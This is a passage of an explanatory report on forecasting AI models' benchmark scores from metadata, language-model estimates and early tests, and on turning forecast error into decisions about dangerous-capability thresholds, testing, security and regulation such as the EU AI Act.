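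The earlier forecast for a new Qwen model was 31%, or −0.80 in log-odds. If experts have good evidence of a better training method and propose adding 0.40, the adjusted forecast is −0.40, or 40%. If the model then scores 36%, or −0.58, the experts were right about the direction but should have added only 0.22. The adjusted forecast missed by 0.18 and the baseline by 0.22, so the adjustment helped slightly.

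After a few dozen forecasts, the forecaster can estimate how much of each adjustment to keep by fitting

actual score − baseline = b × adjustment + error,

with all scores in log-odds. If b is 1, the adjustments are the right size on average. If b is 0, they contain no useful information. Adding the full adjustment reduces the average squared error only if b is above 0.5, so experts can know something real and still make the forecasts worse by overreacting. In that case the forecaster should multiply future adjustments by b instead of ignoring them. With a b of 0.4, for example, a proposed 0.40 becomes 0.16, and the Qwen forecast rises from 31% to about 35%.

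The record also shows when experts adjust forecasts too much. If experts can explain a quarter of the variance in the baseline's residuals, and those residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, well-judged adjustments will have a standard deviation of 0.25. Experts who regularly move forecasts by 0.5 or more are implicitly claiming to foresee nearly everything the baseline misses. Even well-judged adjustments would lower the RMSE by only 13%, for example from 12 percentage points to a little over 10.

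## Asking a language model or running a few tests first

A forecaster who can't assemble a panel of experts can ask a language model the same question, since it was trained on a lot of text about AI systems and their test results. Someone with access to the new model can instead run a few tests and use the results to predict the rest. This second approach uses more than metadata, but it shows how much the first test results improve predictions.

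### Asking about a named system

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, describe their entry in a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each entry is a program that predicts whether an AI system will answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. The program can see up to 31 of the system's graded answers, but the organisers also score the predictions it makes before seeing any. For those first predictions, Shan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 what share of the questions the system would get right.

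Their prompt gave the system's name, developer, release date, scaffold and reasoning effort. It also included up to eight sample questions from the benchmark and eight solved examples from other benchmarks, each with a system's measured accuracy. In the cases below, it contained no results from the benchmark being predicted.

The quality of the estimates was expressed as the number of graded answers needed to estimate accuracy equally well. After seeing k correct answers out of n, one can estimate the system's accuracy as (k+1)/(n+2). If the true accuracy is 50%, this estimate has a root-mean-square error of 17 percentage points with four answers and 14 with eight.

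Claude's estimates had an RMSE of 0.17 on 277 cases, each pairing one system with one benchmark, compared with 0.20 for always guessing 50%. An estimate was as useful as four test answers, though the 90% interval runs from 0 to 10. On 400 cases from benchmarks that Shan and colleagues downloaded after submitting their final program, Claude's RMSE was 0.13, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%, and an estimate was as useful as eight test answers.

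Direct forecasts from compute had an RMSE of 0.119 in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues. By the measure above, a metadata baseline with that error would be as useful as about 14 answers from a system that scores 50%. But that baseline could learn from past scores on the benchmark, whereas Claude had only a few sample questions.

Language models were better at ordering systems than at predicting their exact scores. On 357 cases, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon ordered 77 to 80% of pairs correctly, while assuming that the newer system is better was correct for 64%. If each benchmark counts equally instead of each pair, the models score 71 to 75% and the assumption scores 63%.

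Nearly all of this information came from the system's name. In a larger set of cases, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when the prompt identified the system only by name, and 82.0% with the full description. When Shan and colleagues hid the name, developer and release date on 71 cases, the RMSE rose from 0.141 to 0.211, almost as high as the 0.217 for a constant guess.

A simple regression can extract some of the same information. Shan and colleagues fitted one using the developer, the release date and features of the model's name (the parameter count, the version number and words such as "mini" or "pro"), but left out training compute. It ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly, about 7 percentage points fewer than Claude.

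### Systems newer than the language model

The systems in these ordering tests were all older than the language models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. An unreleased model always comes after the cutoff, so a language model can't have read anything about how it performs.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each language model ordered a pair correctly than sorting by release date did. It lists systems released before and after that language model's cutoff separately.

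| Language model | Data | Lead before cutoff | Lead after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Competition and newer benchmarks, each pair counted once | 16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Same | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Same, each benchmark counted once | 21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI's public scores, each benchmark counted once | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Same | 10 | 7 |

Claude's lead of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 5 to 12, was measured on 26 benchmarks and 44 systems released after the cutoff. On the same data, Claude was only 3 points ahead of the regression on name features, and the interval for that difference reaches zero.

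Even the 8 points came from comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems with those of other developers. Within each of these two groups, Claude predicted no better than the release date did. A baseline with developer effects already includes such information, so asking Claude would probably add little to it.

Claude had similar problems with new benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after its cutoff, the share of pairs it ordered correctly was only 2 percentage points higher than the share from ordering by release date (interval −1 to +6). In a pilot with 13 cases on systems released from June 2026 onwards, its estimates had an RMSE of 0.30, compared with 0.32 for guessing 50% every time. Thirteen cases are too few to measure the error precisely, but the pilot gave no evidence that Claude could predict the scores of the newest systems.

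The best way to rank the newer systems was by their published scores on other benchmarks, which put 83% of pairs in the right order. A forecaster doesn't have those scores before anyone has tested the model.

### How recall can pass for foresight

Suppose someone asks a language model in December how a system released that April scores on a benchmark. The answer may be accurate because the language model is good at forecasting, because its training data described that generation of systems well, or because the data included the score itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* calls these three components skill, recency and leakage.

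The usual check for leakage is to compare a language model's accuracy on outcomes before and after its cutoff. Much higher accuracy before the cutoff is taken as a sign that the model remembered the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows that accuracy can also fall over time without memorisation. It scored five leading models on questions about world events that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because their knowledge was fresher for events close to the cutoff.

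The same two explanations could explain Claude's results. Its lead over ordering by release date halved for systems released after the cutoff. The regression on name features has no stored information about individual systems, yet its accuracy fell by about as much, so newer systems were harder to order from their metadata by any method. Claude may also have remembered the scores of older systems, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did.

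A vague memory is enough to distort a backtest. Suppose that a language model would honestly forecast a score of 60%, the true score is 80%, and a half-remembered review moves the forecast to 70%. The error falls from 20 points to 10, and the squared error from 400 to 100. Half of the leaked information has removed three quarters of the squared error. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, it removes a fraction

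1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

of the squared error. With w = 0.3, that is already 51%.

To measure leakage, a tester needs an outside reference. One option is a known cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around that date, while memorised answers stop there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff is evidence of leakage. Another option is a second language model whose cutoff is too early for it to have memorised the same outcomes, provided that fresher knowledge would affect both models in the same way. In the paper's tests, these methods showed one sign of leakage at a cutoff among leading models, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

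*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests economic forecasts based on central-bank statements, using a series of models with known cutoffs, and finds that modern language models remember outcomes that models without access to later text could not know. It also warns against comparing a language model with chance, since a model that has never seen the outcome may still do better than chance. So the comparisons with release date and name features tell us more about Claude than the comparison with a 50% guess. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that leakage takes many forms and that researchers should be careful about claims that language models forecast as well as people.

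When a language model predicts how an untested system will perform, it can't rely on remembered scores or the system's reputation, because neither exists yet, so its accuracy depends on forecasting skill. The safest way to measure that skill is to save the language model's forecasts before the results exist and score them alongside the baseline's.

### Forecasting scores on a new test

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) saved some forecasts in this way in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, but they asked a different question. They collected 2,290 experimental results from papers and described each test and how the researchers had run it, leaving out the test's name and any scores. They then asked GPT-5 to predict the score of the tested model, which was always GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

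GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Always predicting the set's average score gave average errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average score. GPT-5's error was about the same for old and new results, so memorized results probably explain little of its advantage.

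These forecasts show that a language model can estimate how hard a new test will be for a familiar model, but not that it can predict how a new model will do. The ability could still be useful for a new test of dangerous capabilities, because a baseline requires past scores and such a test may have none. A language model's estimate, which is typically off by 15 points, may then be the only numerical starting point.

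Forecasters should be cautious about such estimates for long tasks. Park and colleagues examined GPT-5's 100 least accurate forecasts on tests scored by accuracy. In 32% of them, GPT-5 had underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. For example, a model that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. In another 34%, the forecast was too close to the score expected from guessing.

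Web search can also reveal the answers in a backtest. When Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 use its built-in search on the older results, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable. They switched to a restricted search tool that excluded those papers, and the average error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points. In a live forecast, the language model can search freely because the answer isn't available anywhere.

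### Why a few scores predict many others

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most, so its scores on a few benchmarks can help predict its scores on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this pattern into a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

Across 77 base models from 21 families, a single weighted average of benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. The first measures general ability, the second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Three numbers can therefore describe each model fairly well.

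Ruan and colleagues link these numbers to compute and to new tasks with two equations. In simplified form, with S standing for a model's position on the three measures, they are:

log-odds of the score on a new task = a + b × S

S = c + d × log(compute)

The values of a and b depend on the task but are the same for all families, while c and d differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. A forecaster with only metadata needs both equations and has to guess c and d for an unfamiliar family. A few test scores can be more useful than an exact compute figure, because the forecaster can calculate S from them and then needs only the first equation.

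To test the method, they fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models on tasks where other researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. Predictions based on S were much more accurate than those based on compute. The researchers also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

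They also predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks from the performance of weaker models, but they tested their predictions on only two held-out models for one set and one for the other. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues is better evidence about newer models. In that backtest, predictions from a general factor based on other scores had a root mean square error a third lower than that of predictions from compute.

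### Predicting a new model from one, five or ten scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the same idea to a table of public scores in which more than three quarters of the cells are empty. Their program estimates each missing score by adding an average, adjustments for the model and the benchmark, and a correction for how well the two suit each other. It converts percentage scores to log-odds and estimates the correction from two factors per model.

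They chose two factors because two predicted hidden scores best. The first factor again measures general ability. The second mostly separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web research. In the largest completely filled parts of the table, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation, although most of those parts contain only six to eleven models.

In the test relevant to forecasters, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they used only data from models released before it, plus one, five or ten of its own scores chosen at random. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

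Revealed scores count as having no error, so these figures exaggerate the improvement most for models with few published scores. The table shows this effect by grouping the models by how many published scores they have. It gives the median of the models' errors in each group, calculated from the results that Zeng and Papailiopoulos list for each model.

| Models | One score known | Five scores known | Ten scores known |
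|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 models with fewer than 30 scores | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 models with 40 or more scores | 9.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The problem is clearest for Grok 3 Beta, which has 21 scores. Revealing ten of them sets almost half of its errors to zero, so its reported median of 0.5 points is close to the smallest error among the hidden scores. GPT-5's figures are more informative because it has 67 scores. Its median error fell from 14.0 points with one known score to 4.7 with five, but only to 4.2 with ten, so the second five scores helped much less than the overall figures suggest.

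Some misses are also much larger than the median. In a separate test on scores hidden at random, the intervals that contained 90% of the true scores were about 27 points wide on average. Predictions are less certain for a benchmark that few models have taken, which is often true of a new test of dangerous capabilities. A typical 80% interval was 32 points wide when only five other models had scores on a benchmark, and 23 points wide when 20 did.

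Language models can also predict missing benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and the results of five similar models, then asked for a missing score. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 when it did not. Their own program had a median error of 4.63. Including the names reduced GPT-5.5's error by about a point, but part of that improvement may have come from GPT-5.5 having memorized the published scores.

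### Choosing what to run

The tests should differ from one another and cover the ability the forecaster cares about. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predicted the other scores in their table and got GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (a programming contest), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. This set had a median error of 3.93 points, and a cheaper set had a median error of 4.55. They chose both sets using the same scores they then predicted, so the errors on new models would probably be larger.

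A single test leaves more uncertainty, even among leading models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts scores on GPQA Diamond from scores on SWE-bench Verified for 34 such models. The correlation is 0.72, the RMSE is 8.2 points, and the 95% range is about 16 points on either side of the prediction. Knowing the developer still helps after the first test result, because Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than predicted and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower.

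One can also run the model on a random sample of questions from the target benchmark. If the model would score 50% on the full benchmark, its average over 50 questions will typically be off by 7 percentage points. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested whether using the results of earlier models gives a more accurate estimate than this average. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using at most 50 questions per new model.

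Fitting a regression to the earlier models' results reduced the error by 37% on average when the new models resembled the earlier ones. When the new models were stronger than all the earlier ones, most methods did no better than the simple average, though one still helped modestly. Someone testing a model that may be stronger than all earlier ones can therefore just count the correct answers, without a correction learned from weaker models.

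### Combining test results with the baseline

The metadata forecast is still useful after the first tests, as a starting point that the forecaster can adjust based on the results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest adding metadata to their method for models that don't resemble any earlier one.

A forecaster who has results from a different benchmark should use the residual on that benchmark rather than the raw score. The earlier baseline forecast for a new Qwen model was 31% on MMLU-Pro, or −0.80 in log-odds. Suppose the model's residual on a science test is +0.5, meaning it scores 0.5 higher in log-odds than its baseline forecast. If residuals on the two tests have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the MMLU-Pro forecast should rise by 0.25, to −0.55 or about 37%. The rough 80% range moves from 19–46% to 25–50%.

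The range remains wide because a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the residual by only 13%. Five tests, each correlated at 0.5 with the target and with one another, would reduce it by 24%, and adding more such tests could not reduce it by more than 29%. A forecaster can estimate this correlation from past models. The estimate will usually be lower than the correlation between the raw scores, because those also rise together with compute and date.

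With graded answers from the target benchmark, the method that Shan and colleagues used is simpler. They first moved the language model's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%, to allow for overconfidence, and then counted it as four answers. An estimate of 80% becomes 72.5%. If the system gets two of its first five questions right, the new forecast is

(2 + 4 × 0.725) / (5 + 4) = 54%.

If the model gets 12 of 31 right, the forecast is 43%, close to the 39% it scored. In simulations, the starting estimate made almost no difference after about seven answers. The same formula works with a metadata baseline as the starting estimate, which should count for more than four answers if its past errors have been smaller.

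### When early tests mislead

A developer can run these tests on a snapshot before training has finished, and may let a government run them too. None of these studies measured how well results from unfinished snapshots predict the final model's results, but several of their findings suggest that snapshot results can be misleading even when the tests are accurate.

Later training may raise some scores much more than others. According to the study of near-top scores by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, post-training adds little to MMLU-Pro scores but a lot to competition mathematics scores. An early score therefore predicts the final score better on MMLU-Pro than on competition mathematics. A table of finished models will also give the wrong relationship between the two tests for a snapshot that has not yet had the same post-training.

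The way a tester prompts the snapshot also matters. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for base models that answered school mathematics problems directly and for base models that first wrote out their reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped models with more general knowledge and coding ability more. A tester therefore can't estimate how well a snapshot would do with written reasoning by adding the average benefit seen in weaker models to its direct-answer score. It is better to compare the snapshot with base models tested in the same way, and to forecast the effect of later training separately.

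Differences in testing software can also be mistaken for progress or decline. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that switching software can change a score on the same benchmark by more than five points, and that repeated runs with the same prompts can differ by one to three points. A developer's quick internal test may therefore differ from the published result even if the model has not changed.

Predictions from a few tests are least reliable for models unlike any in the data. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores each, the predictions were worse if the program had learned from the oldest third than from the middle third. A snapshot trained with a new method is also hard to predict, because the usual relationships between benchmarks may no longer hold. The tester should then run the target test directly as soon as the snapshot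 can do it, and again after each major stage of training.

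## Turning forecast error into a decision

Whether a ten-point error matters depends on how someone uses the forecast. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores above a certain level on some test, and call this level the danger line. A developer or regulator has to decide whether to act before anyone has run the test.

### The options and the two kinds of mistake

Before evaluation, they can order tests, tighten security around the model, limit its use inside the company, delay its release, or do nothing.

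Taking precautions against a model that turns out to be harmless is a false alarm, and the harm it does depends on the precaution. Running evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Tighter security slows the staff who work with the model, and limits on internal use take a tool away from them. A delay costs the developer sales and keeps the model from people who would have used it well, including those who defend computer systems.

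A miss means doing nothing about a dangerous model. Someone may then steal the model, it may cause damage during internal use, or a customer may use it for an attack.

GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it expected the trend to continue and was therefore planning as though every new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework.

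OpenAI took stronger steps once it had some test results. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of the company's upcoming model Astra could not rule out the "Critical" level, which is above "High". OpenAI restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules.

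### When to act

Let p be the probability that the model is above the danger line, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the model is below the line, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the model is above the line, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > F / (F + M).

Both costs are relative to the right decision, so M is the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the cost of acting.

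The bar depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the bar is 1/11, or 9.1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives it for releasing an AI model.

Suppose the forecast is 50%, the danger line is 60%, and the standard error is 10 points, roughly the error in the backtests described earlier. The model will score above the line only if the forecast is too low by more than one standard error. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the probability of that is 16%. This is above the bar of 9.1%, so the developer should act even though the model is probably harmless.

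Suppose the developer first runs five other tests, and the forecast stays at 50%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had a median error of 4.83 points when they knew five scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard error is about 7.2 points. The line is now 1.4 standard errors away and the probability of crossing it falls to 8%, so the developer should not act.

That conclusion depends on the figure of 4.83, which, as explained earlier, is somewhat too low. With the 5.6 points found for models with many published scores, the standard error is 8.3 and the probability is 11%, so the developer should act after all.

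### The safety margin

The same rule can be stated as a safety margin, the distance below the danger line at which to start acting. At a cost ratio of ten, the margin is 1.34 standard errors, because 9.1% of outcomes in a normal distribution are more than 1.34 standard errors above the average.

With a standard error of 10 points, the margin is 13.4 points, and the developer should act on any forecast above 46.6%. With a standard error of 7.2 points, the margin falls to 9.6 points and the cut-off rises to 50.4%. The forecast for the model in the example is less than half a point below this higher cut-off, so the developer would not need to act.

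Under the European code of practice, developers should also set a margin that reflects past errors. This includes considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025), which they can measure with a backtest.

METR used a margin of this kind in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected how far OpenAI's models might get by April 2026. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged the risk low because it thought even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for the dangers it was considering.

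Acting when the forecast's 97.5th percentile exceeds the threshold means acting when the probability of crossing it is more than 2.5%. That is the right cutoff if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. However, METR's projection assumes that the trend continues, and METR said it could not rule out a break. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified.

### What an early test is worth

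Five early tests will usually change the forecast as well as reduce its error. To decide whether the tests are worth running, the developer has to consider all the results they might produce.

In the example, the standard error falls from 10 points to 7.2. If the forecaster's uncertainty is well calibrated, the new forecast will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points. It will be below the cut-off of 50.4% about 53% of the time. The average probability of danger is 3% in those cases and 30% in the rest. The average over all cases is still 16%, because a forecaster can't expect a test to make a model look safer.

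The table compares the expected costs, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 10.

| | Probability of a false alarm | Probability of a miss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without testing | 84% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 16% | 1.59 |
| Run five tests, then decide | 33% | 1.6% | 0.49 |

The tests save 0.35, so they are worth up to 35% of the cost of a false alarm. If a needless action would cost $1 million, the developer should pay up to $350,000 for the tests, including the cost of waiting for them. If a needless action would cost only $10,000, the tests are worth at most $3,500, and it may be simpler to act straight away. A perfect test would save 0.84, so the five imperfect ones provide about two fifths of that saving.

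A test is less valuable when its result is unlikely to change the decision. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer would do nothing without the tests and almost always do nothing after them, so the tests reduce expected harm by only 2% of the harm from one false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the developer would usually act with or without the tests, and the reduction is 11%.

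### Other cost ratios and thicker tails

These calculations assume normally distributed errors, which makes very large misses extremely rare. Such misses are more common in real forecasts, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their own errors as heavy-tailed. For example, OpenAI's hacking scores rose by 49 points in three months. If a forecaster had expected no change, with a standard error of 10 points, a normal distribution would put the probability of a rise that large at about one in two million. That is too low to be believable, even though no change was a poor forecast for a specialised coding model.

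A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has much thicker tails and would make the probability about one in 600. The choice of three is arbitrary, but the comparison shows how the safety margin depends on the tails. Both distributions in this table have a standard error of 10 points.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above this probability | Margin, normal errors | Margin, thick-tailed errors |
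|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 17% | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30.9 | 59.0 |

Thick tails reduce the margin at low cost ratios because, for a given standard error, a few very large errors mean that most others must be smaller. In the example without early tests, the probability of passing 60% falls from 16% to 9.1%, which is almost exactly at the bar.

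Thick tails have the opposite effect after the five tests, because there the known figure is the median error. If half of the errors are below 4.83 points, thick tails raise the probability from 8% to 11%, which is above the bar. A forecaster should therefore look at the whole list of past errors instead of converting a single summary figure into a probability.

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the margin for thick-tailed errors is 59 points. With the line at 60%, the developer would have to act on any forecast above 1%, so the forecast barely affects the decision.

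### Errors that affect every new model

Errors in different forecasts are often related. For example, a new training method that improves all developers' models can make the baseline too low for all of them at once.

Suppose ten new models are each forecast to score 50%, with the same danger line and standard error as before. On average, 1.6 will pass the line, whether or not their errors are related. The table shows how much that number can vary if half the variance comes from an error that all ten share.

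| | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| No model passes the line | 18% | 46% |
| Five or more pass the line | 1.3% | 11% |

If each dangerous model does the same harm however many there are, the rule for a single model does not change. But five at once may do more than five times the harm of one, for example because testers and security teams can't deal with them all. In that case, a regulator responsible for all ten models should use a higher cost ratio than someone who looks at each model separately.

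Shared errors also make past accuracy harder to judge. Kaur uses a standard correction for related observations, in that case test prompts written from the same template. It divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within the group. For ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so they provide only about as much information about the baseline's average error as 1.8 independent models would.

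A backtest from a period when the trend held steady can entirely miss the error that forecasts share. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a change in the trend adds a shared error with the same standard deviation, the total standard error is 14.1 points. This raises the probability of passing the line from 16% to 24%.

On the other hand, one model's test result can now improve the forecasts for the others. Suppose half of the error variance is shared and the first of the ten models scores 60%, ten points above its forecast. The forecasts for the other nine should rise by five points, to 55%. Their standard error falls to 8.7 points, but each model's probability of passing the line rises to 28%. Testing one model early can therefore be more useful to a regulator than to that model's developer.

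Measurements can share errors as well. METR notes that the errors in its time horizons are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If those tasks make one model look too weak, they probably do the same to the next.

### Disputed costs

The harm from failing to predict a dangerous capability is the hardest number to estimate. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But they describe a model's capabilities as sources of risk, because harm also requires other conditions, such as someone who misuses the model and a vulnerable target.

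If a missed danger adds a 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $10 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100,000. Reasonable people could defend either probability, though the two differ by a factor of 100.

People also disagree because a developer bears the cost of a delay, while most of the harm from an attack falls on others. At a cost ratio of ten, the harm that acting would prevent is 11 times the cost of acting, so acting is justified when the probability is above 9.1%. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, the threshold rises to 91%.

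It helps to report how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be to justify acting. At a probability of 16%, that ratio is 5.3, so people who disagree about whether a miss is 20 or 200 times as bad can still agree to act. The kidney study similarly reports results for seven ratios, from 0.1 to 9.

### Danger lines without a score

Companies and governments rarely define danger as a score. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, requires a model to develop working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or which benchmark score would correspond to that ability. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize the phrase "meaningful uplift" in rules on biological weapons.

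A forecaster then has to estimate the line as well. If experts place it at 60% with a standard error of 5 points, and their error is independent of the forecast's, the combined standard error is 11.2 points and the probability of passing the line is 19%. The added uncertainty makes little difference here, but an error in the line affects the decision on every model, and better forecasts will not remove it.

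### Gaming the metadata

A developer that knows which facts trigger action can change them. The compute figures that Pimpale and colleagues used cover only pre-training, so a developer could move effort into reinforcement learning and appear to have trained a weaker model. It could also distil a small model from a large one, or present a major change as a minor update. These choices may be legal and commercially sensible, but they make the baseline's forecasts too low.

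Suppose the score on the danger test depends on compute in the same way MMLU-Pro scores do. If a developer reports only a third of the compute it used, the forecast score falls from 50% to 41%. The estimated probability of passing the line falls from 16% to 3%, so the rule no longer requires action. If the developer understates compute by 30%, the forecast is 47% and the probability is 9.6%, just high enough to require action.

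Safety requirements that tighten gradually give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes requirements based on a model's effective training compute, autonomy and reach. A coordinator would recalculate the requirements whenever the model's reach changed. Developers could still understate these inputs, but a small understatement would gain them less than under an all-or-nothing rule.

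A regulator can also test some models at random, including ones with low forecasts. If it tests only the models that the baseline flags, it will rarely discover the ones that the baseline missed. Random tests make gaming the baseline riskier and provide the data needed to correct it.

### Which actions can rest on a forecast

The table applies the rule to four actions, with the danger line at 60% and normally distributed errors of 10 points. The costs are invented. We assume that a missed danger does $10 million of harm and that each action would prevent all of it, although a test does so only if someone acts on the result. The bar for each action is therefore its cost divided by $10 million.

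| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Act above this probability | Act above this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a few tests | $10,000 | 0.1% | 29% |
| Tighten security | $1 million | 10% | 47% |
| Limit internal use | $5 million | 50% | 60% |
| Delay release | $8 million | 80% | 68% |

A model that is forecast to score 50% would get early tests and tighter security, but no limits on internal use and no delay. Current forecasts are accurate enough to justify ordering a test, because a false alarm does little harm. If forecast errors are thick-tailed, the developer should test nearly every model and use the forecast mainly to decide which to test first. The developer can also base temporary security measures on a forecast, since it can relax them after a reassuring result.

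Justifying a long delay usually requires a direct test. A forecast with a standard error of 10 points justifies a delay only if it is more than eight points above the threshold. A direct test with a standard error of 3 points would justify a delay if the result were 63%. Waiting for such a test is reasonable as long as the model stays under tight security.

The developer also needs to measure a model's capabilities before removing safeguards if the model may be near a capability threshold, and it needs to allow a margin for error in that measurement. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimated time horizon, and it was still 2.3 times the estimate after METR added more tasks.

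A release decision takes far more testing when harmful behaviour is rare. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one to one in 200, the regulator needs 915 independent prompts with no harmful answers before approving release. If a metadata forecast had already lowered the probability of an unsafe model to 16%, about 580 would be enough. But if both kinds of model gave harmful answers a hundred times less often, the regulator would need about 92,000 prompts without the forecast and more than 58,000 with it.

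## Laws and company rules that act before evaluation

Some laws already use training compute to predict danger. The European Union, California and New York each attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, whatever their test scores. Several AI companies have had similar rules. Any such rule will be wrong about some models, so it matters how errors are found and who can correct them.

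### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's published text as of July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, describes compute as one of the "relevant approximations" of capability and states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk.

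Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and keep monitoring its compute use if the estimate falls below the threshold. The duty to notify can therefore arise before training. Once the model actually meets the condition, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

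A developer can contest the presumption under *Article 52* by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The guidelines call for evidence in the form of actual or forecast benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses", and recommend adding details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques.

A smaller error makes that forecast more persuasive. Suppose the best current model scores 80% on a suitable test and the new model's forecast is 50%, with a standard error of 10 points. The probability that the new model would match the best one is about 0.1% if errors are normal, or 0.7% with the thick-tailed distribution used earlier. If the forecast is 70%, the probability with normal errors is 16%, which is too high for a convincing rebuttal. The developer bears the burden of proof, and safeguards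 don't count as evidence that a model lacks systemic risk.

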